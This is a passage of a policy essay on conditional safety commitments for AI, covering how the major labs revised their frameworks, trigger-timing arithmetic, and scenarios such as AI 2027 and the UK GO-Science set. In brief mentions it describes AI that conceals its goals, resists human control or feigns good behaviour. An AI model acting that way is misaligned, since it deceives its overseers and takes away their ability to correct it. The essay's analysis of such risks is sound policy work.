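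Christian and colleagues didn't test the cost of false alarms, because they chose the recipients before the flood. A false alarm in such a programme is fairly cheap, since poor families can use the cash anyway. Halting the release of a harmless AI model could cost far more. A government might therefore reasonably want a higher probability before halting a release, unless the harm it feared was also much larger.

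### Karnofsky's proposal for AI

Holden Karnofsky explained how conditional commitments could work for AI in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September of that year.

His main example is a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model gave such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent, the developer could release it only in a form that reliably would not give determined users this help. The developer would also have to store the model where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

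| | Thames Barrier | Flood cash in Bangladesh | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sea level within 30 years of the barrier's limit | Forecast of a severe flood | Model can coach a novice to make a weapon |
| Measurement | Sea-level records and projections | River forecasts | Tests of the model |
| Response | Choose and build a replacement | Send cash | Secure the model and hold it back until safeguards work |
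| Preparation time | About 30 years | About 10 days | Depends on the safeguard |
| Party bound | Environment Agency | World Food Programme | AI developer |

Measuring the trigger is much harder for AI than for a river. Nobody should run the obvious test, which would be to give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they produce a weapon. Developers instead use tests that are easier to run, such as questions about biology. These can identify models that are probably not dangerous, but they can't establish whether the other models are. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards required when tests suggest the ability is near, before it is clearly present.

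He acknowledged that the proposal suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He warned that if extremely dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be ready. He also didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits. For early promises, he suggested a possible escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a rival that had made no such promise was about to overtake it.

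### What the companies promised and what they changed

By September 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had detailed frameworks. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, OpenAI would release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing any model whose risk stayed above "high". Anthropic would pause training if it couldn't meet the safeguards a model required. Google DeepMind said it would put work on hold or add other protocols, and it decided case by case which safeguards to apply at a threshold.

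Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its commitments, which makes its record the easiest to follow. In October 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its next class of models, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard, with the promised safeguards in place but under the easier requirements.

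Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 revision the policy's most significant update yet. The previous version set capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and it included a commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped the pledge to pause, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports, industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

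The roadmap's goals can have target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method that was at least as good as the company's outside testers at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. But a company can meet a target date and still be too late if a dangerous model arrives first, which conditional commitments are meant to prevent.

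In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their commitments depend on what competitors did. OpenAI's April revision of its framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI said publicly that it was doing so. In February, Google DeepMind revised its own framework to recommend a level of security for each threshold, as it had said it would, but warned that whether it adopted those levels might depend on what others did. OpenAI's revision also removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September.

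| Original commitment | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: stronger safeguards for models that might help make weapons | Met in May 2025, after it narrowed the security standard |
| Anthropic: tests every three months | Weakened to every six months in 2024 |
| Anthropic: pause training if safeguards aren't ready | Replaced in February 2026 |
| OpenAI: no release above "medium" risk after safeguards | Weakened in 2025 by an exception tied to rivals |
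| Google DeepMind: match safeguards to thresholds | Partly met in 2025, as recommendations |

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with the stronger safeguards and with getting the other two companies to write frameworks, an idea that later entered state law. He adds that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

The argument about competitors is serious, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. But competition between AI companies was already well known in 2023, and a pledge that lapses when rivals press ahead will fail in many of the situations people wanted it for.

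The agency also revised the Thames plan, but it moved the deadlines and kept the required heights, whereas the AI companies changed what counts as dangerous and what they would do about it. Some of these revisions were improvements, such as a threshold Anthropic added in 2025 for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. We should expect some corrections in such a new field. But when a company benefits from its own revision, outsiders have difficulty telling whether it corrected a mistake or backed away from a commitment.

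### A threshold that was hard to measure

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In early February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised to do for models of that ability. In April it clarified that the threshold meant a doubling in the pace at which AI's overall capabilities improve, not a doubling of researchers' productivity.

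METR checked the company's assessment in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model probably hadn't crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

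It is sensible to act on expected models, just as it is to send cash before a forecast flood. But if METR's suspicion about July is right, the warning came almost four months late. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's time horizon would have roughly doubled during that delay.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that its safeguards could keep up. So a company can do more than its written policy requires. But the old pledge would have covered training as well as release, and a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

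*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what people would have promised in 2020. It argues that they would have promised to pause if AI seemed to deceive people or feign good behaviour, which has since happened. This is speculative, since nobody made the promise and people in 2020 might have chosen their triggers badly. But people get used to each new ability as it arrives, which is a good reason to write the triggers down early.

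### When the response takes longer than the warning

In Nepal, the trigger in Christian and colleagues' experiment went off on 8 October 2022. The river peaked the next day, and the first payments arrived on 11 October. The forecast was right and the money was ready, but the warning was too short to pay people before the peak.

To avoid this, a government has to set the trigger below the danger level by the amount of progress that will happen while it prepares:

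Trigger = danger level − (rate of progress × preparation time)

If the sea rises by 4.5 millimetres a year and a new barrier takes 30 years, London has to decide to build it by the time the sea is 13.5 centimetres below the height at which the old barrier stops being good enough. If the sea rises twice as fast, London has to decide by the time the sea is 27 centimetres below that height.

AI's time horizon grows by doubling, so the subtraction becomes a division:

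Trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that some danger begins at a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours.

| Preparation time | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Trigger if it doubles every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 94 hours | 53 hours |
| 6 months | 53 hours | 17 hours |
| 1 year | 17 hours | 1.6 hours |
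| 2 years | 1.6 hours | 1 minute |

Public models already reach task lengths of up to 27 hours. At the current pace, they have therefore passed the trigger for a safeguard that takes a year, and would reach the trigger for a six-month safeguard about three and a half months after METR's November measurement. For a four-year safeguard, the trigger would have been a task of about one minute. If the danger begins at one working month, a government that wants the four-year safeguard has to start without waiting for any trigger.

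Infrequent testing makes this worse. If a company tests its models every six months, the horizon can more than triple between tests, so the company has to add those six months to the preparation time. A safeguard that takes six months to prepare then needs the same trigger as one that takes a year.

The last column shows what happens if AI starts to speed up its own development. A government that can't rule this out should use the faster rate and accept that it will sometimes prepare too early. It can limit the harm from doing so by using two triggers, as the World Food Programme did in Bangladesh. It could train inspectors and draft an emergency order at the first trigger, and restrict releases only at the second.

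### Voluntary promises and laws

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". This is a conditional commitment, but the condition is the company's own belief, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has been met.

A law can assign the measurement to someone other than the companies. It can also bind every company in the country, which removes much of the argument about competitors, except foreign ones. Karnofsky thought regulators might be able to write rules based on proven commitments after about two years, which would be roughly now.

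So far, laws have mostly let companies decide what to promise. California's SB 53, for example, was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it had no provision preventing this. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering giving legal force to the voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September.

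A legal trigger can also be set so close to the danger that it leaves hardly any time to prepare. For example, a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates complained this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company said it would revise the bill.

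Laws are also slow to correct. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and a legislature could hardly have kept up. Legislators could specify the response, the deadline and who does the measuring, and let an agency choose the tests. The agency could tighten a threshold at once, but it would have to publish its reasons and wait several months before loosening one. Under a rule like that, Anthropic couldn't have narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it.

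## Scenarios as a basis for decisions

A government that sets a trigger has to imagine what will happen between the warning and the danger. One way to do this is to write a scenario, a detailed account of one possible future. People write scenarios to forecast events, test policies or describe a goal. A scenario that is good for one purpose can be useless for another, so officials need to know the purpose of the one they are reading.

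### AI 2027 as a forecast

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, as their best guess about the next few years. In it, an American company automates coding and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told the Lawfare podcast that it was a "scenario forecast" and only one of many possibilities. His co-author Eli Lifland acknowledged in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work out specific hypotheses even when a particular one is unlikely.

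According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*. When The New York Times asked him in May 2025 whether the United States could pause AI development if it had to, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He was therefore willing to discuss a pause, but no decision of his can be traced to *AI 2027*.

The group's dates then moved later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2027 when the group began drafting the scenario in January 2024 and 2028 when they published it. By January 2026 his median was December 2030. Lifland's median went from 2031 to 2035 over the nine months after publication.

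Some of the press treated this as a reprieve. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the new forecast for superintelligence was 2034, and eWeek published *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026). The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a date from its new model, and had attributed that date to Kokotajlo although it came from Lifland's assumptions. Comparing 2027 with 2034 suggested a delay of seven years, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by less than three. The misreading suited anyone who already thought the early dates had been refuted, as some White House advisers did after GPT-5.

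The delay didn't last. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In November, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported for Defense One that superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

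Because the story is so detailed, people can check more than its dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. The first grading gave 58 to 66 percent when averaged over categories of prediction, and 75 to 84 percent when averaged over individual predictions. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. If that pace held, an event the story dates to April 2027 would happen between about June 2027 and February 2028. This is a good record so far for a story with such an early date, although the people grading the story also wrote it.

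The story's political predictions have been less accurate. In the story, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority by mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this. They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't reached the level of security the story gives its leading company. Their forecast of the gap between the best US and Chinese models was closer: they had predicted about six months and now estimated about four. A minister could reasonably take the story's pace of technical progress more seriously than its account of what governments will do, but Vance's main doubt about a pause was about what China's government would do.

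### The UK scenarios as a test of policies

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) writes scenarios so that officials can test policies against them. It prepared the first set quickly for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and published it in April 2025 as *AI 2030 Scenarios*. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set and explains the method.

With help from more than 70 experts, GO-Science chose five factors that were important and highly uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Each factor became an axis with two extremes, giving 32 combinations. GO-Science removed the implausible or incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition treats job losses as a sixth factor, because reviewers thought the original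 axis for use combined how much people use AI with what it does to their jobs.

The new scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows after 2028, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work and conceals its own goals. None includes action by the British government, so a department can add its own policy and examine where it would fail. The scenarios also have no probabilities, which GO-Science considers outside the scope of the work.

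It's hard to tell whether this has changed anything. GO-Science says that officials across government have used the first set to test policies, but nobody seems to have publicly traced a particular decision to it. The minister Dan Jarvis said in a written answer in February that a government register of AI risks includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). So officials have considered the danger, though they may not have prepared for it.

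The 2026 set also leaves out futures that a department would want to test. In all five scenarios, AI doesn't outperform experts at nearly everything before 2029, although Lifland and colleagues think AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Very fast progress appears only alongside AI that resists human control, so a department can't use the set to test a policy against a fast takeoff in which a few people control an obedient AI.

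The slow end of the scenarios may also be too slow. GO-Science published them in June 2026, and in "Slow Burn" AI in 2030 is still "limited at producing novel insights". That description is part of the lowest setting on the capability axis, and AI's results in mathematics had already made it out of date by the end of 2026.

### Running a policy against many futures

A computer can simulate thousands of combinations of uncertain facts, far more than five stories can cover. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, describes how to use such simulations in a method called robust decision making. Analysts simulate a proposed policy under many different assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, then change the policy to deal with those failures and simulate it again. They aim for a policy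 that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

RAND researchers later used the method with a water agency in southern California. They found that the agency's plan did badly if three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could find out which futures threatened the plan without deciding in advance how likely each one was, and then ask whether the threatening ones were likely enough to justify changing it.

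Suppose, as an invented example, that a danger from AI would do 100 units of harm if nothing were done to prevent it, and that it may arrive in 2, 8 or 20 years. Emergency powers take one year to prepare, cost 2 units and prevent 40 percent of the harm. An inspectorate takes four years, costs 10 and prevents 70 percent. An inspection treaty takes fourteen years, costs 20 and prevents 90 percent. The table gives each policy's cost plus the harm that remains. The last column gives its largest regret, which is the most by which it does worse than the best of the three policies in any one future.

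| Policy | Short timeline (2 years) | Medium timeline (8 years) | Long timeline (20 years) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | 62 | 62 | 62 | 32 |
| Inspectorate | 110 | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| Inspection treaty | 120 | 120 | 30 | 80 |

Each policy is best on one timeline, so people who expect the danger at different times will favour different policies. But the emergency powers fail mildly on every timeline, while the inspectorate fails badly only if the danger comes early. That suggests adopting both. If the inspectorate replaces the emergency powers once it is ready, the two together cost 12, the totals are 72, 42 and 42, and the largest regret falls to 12.

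The combination is never the best choice, but the treaty alone has a lower expected total only if a government is at least 80 percent sure of the long timeline, and few people are that confident.

The result depends on my invented figures for how well each policy works, and real ones would be hard to find. Nobody has run an AI inspectorate, so there are no records comparable to the long rainfall and river flow records that water agencies have. If inspections prevented only 10 percent of the harm, adding them to the emergency powers would waste money. Analysts can vary these assumptions as well as the dates, but they can't simulate a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

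The AI Futures Project has started to test policies with its own model of AI progress. Lifland used it to estimate the effects of a waiting period and of a six-week delay to a company's pretraining, the first large stage of training an AI system. If the company's other research continued, the pretraining delay would set back dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the setback. A measure that sounds strict can therefore achieve very little, and officials would struggle to discover this from a story alone.

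### AI 2040 as a goal

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario describing what it wants to happen, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Companies make their AI research public, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. The group calls this "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". But it does predict the plan's effects, and critics can still test those predictions.

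GO-Science recommends that departments use a similar method called backcasting, in which officials choose a future they would like and work backwards to the steps it needs. This can expose problems that are easy to miss in a slogan such as "We need an international agreement". Someone who writes out how the agreement succeeds has to explain how inspectors would find a secret data centre and what happens if one country leaves. The AI Futures Project thinks that most AI policy proposals fail under this kind of scrutiny. It published separate papers on verification and covert projects to support its own proposal.

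The dates are now the plan's most obvious problem. In July, the story had an agreement arriving in 2029, "only in the nick of time". By November, members of the same group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slowed development. If they are right, the agreement would come about two years after the AI it most needs to precede. Similarly, if a verification system takes even four years to build, governments that want it working in 2029 should have started in 2025.

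Lifland wants the pause to come before the negotiations. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. That solves part of the timing problem, but it depends on a government being willing to pause first. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. This is a fair defence of recommending a goal, but officials who adopt one also need a plan in case they don't reach it.

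### Why a detailed story is persuasive

The more details a story has, the less likely it is that all of them are right. If ten details are independent and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 percent. But extra detail can make a story feel more likely.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them. They ran one of their experiments at a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul, with 115 participants, mostly professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of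 the estimates was 0.14 percent for a suspension and 0.47 percent for both events. The two events together can't be more likely than a suspension, because relations are suspended in every future in which both happen.

Forecasting experience didn't protect these analysts, so it probably won't protect a minister reading *AI 2027*. Some stories may also have more influence than others because they are more vivid. Members of the public who were shown GO-Science's first scenarios found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities.

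The experiment also offers some support for scenarios. Different people answered the two questions, and those asked only about the suspension may not have thought of an invasion of Poland, so their low estimate could have been the mistaken one. A story can remind people of a route to disaster they had overlooked, which makes it reasonable to raise their estimate of the disaster. But it is a mistake to judge that route more likely than the disaster itself. An official can guard against this by estimating the chance of the outcome by any route before estimating the chance of the whole story.

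### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Climate scientists argued in 2001 about whether emissions scenarios should be given probabilities. The IPCC had published 40 scenarios the year before and described them all as equally sound, without giving any of them a probability. Its next assessment projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100, a range that reflected both the differences between scenarios and uncertainty about how the climate would respond.

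Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in the journal *Nature* that policymakers couldn't judge the danger without knowing how likely the top of the range was. He added that if the experts refused to estimate this, less qualified people would. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet. They said there were no repeated trials from which to calculate probabilities, and they feared that invented probabilities would hide the uncertainty.

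Both sides had a point, but Schneider was right about what readers would do. In the same year, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely to calculate a 90 percent range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9 degrees. They stated that assumption openly, but other people later gave one scenario far too much weight without saying so.

That scenario was RCP8.5, a pathway with very high emissions that leads to almost 5 degrees of warming by 2100. Many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual". In a 2020 article in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out that it was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that it generally required a fivefold increase in coal use. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3 degrees. A study that presented RCP8.5 as the expected result of adding no new policies therefore exaggerated the damage. Christopher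 Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario the same year, because total emissions since 2005 had matched it closely. This supported using it up to the middle of the century, but was weaker support for using it to 2100.

Similarly, the title of *AI 2027* gave readers a date that its writers thought somewhat early. The UK scenarios carry the opposite risk, because a reader who sees five of them without probabilities may assume that each has about a 20 percent chance.

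A sensible compromise is to assign probabilities to the few features of a scenario that matter for a decision, and not to the complete story. The chance that everything in "Take-Off" happens is close to zero, but a department deciding how soon a safeguard has to be ready needs to know the chance that AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work by 2030, which is not close to zero. That chance depends partly on what governments do, so Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection still has some force. Forecasters can deal with this by stating a condition, as Lifland and colleagues do when they assume no slowdown.

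### What scenarios add, and whether officials act on it

A scenario describes what might happen before an event, which a forecast of the event's date leaves out. In *AI 2027*, the leading company uses its best models for its own research before the public can buy them. A safety law that applies only when a model goes on sale would therefore come too late to cover that internal use, whatever the year. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation, exposed the same kind of gap. Officials can use a scenario to find such gaps without accepting its dates.

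A single story also hides the alternatives. A department that prepares only for an attack by a rogue AI may be unprepared if criminals misuse an obedient one. Stories also tend to leave out dull obstacles, such as a shortage of inspectors or a parliamentary recess, unless someone who knows about them helps write the story.

Tabletop exercises are meant to bring in that knowledge. Participants play ministers, companies or foreign governments and respond to events that an organiser reveals one at a time. Kokotajlo and Lifland used such exercises to write *AI 2027*. Governments have begun to take part in related work. Canada's Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister, co-hosted a workshop on five AI scenarios, according to the AI Safety Gov Tracker's *AI and National Security*. The related report *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately on the most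 challenging scenarios, but describes its findings as preliminary.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how an AI exercise changed what officials later decided. In public health, where exercises are much more common, researchers have mostly asked participants whether they felt better informed or more confident afterwards. Participants usually say yes, but their answers are weak evidence of how they would perform in an emergency.

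In 2016, around 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe flu outbreak in Britain. The exercise started seven weeks into the imagined outbreak, with the disease already widespread, so officials practised coping with mass illness and death but not stopping the spread. It showed that the country wasn't prepared for such an outbreak, and produced 22 lessons. When COVID-19 arrived more than three years later, the government had still not finished acting on many of them. There had been enough time to fix many of the problems the exercise found, but nobody had made sure that the government did so.
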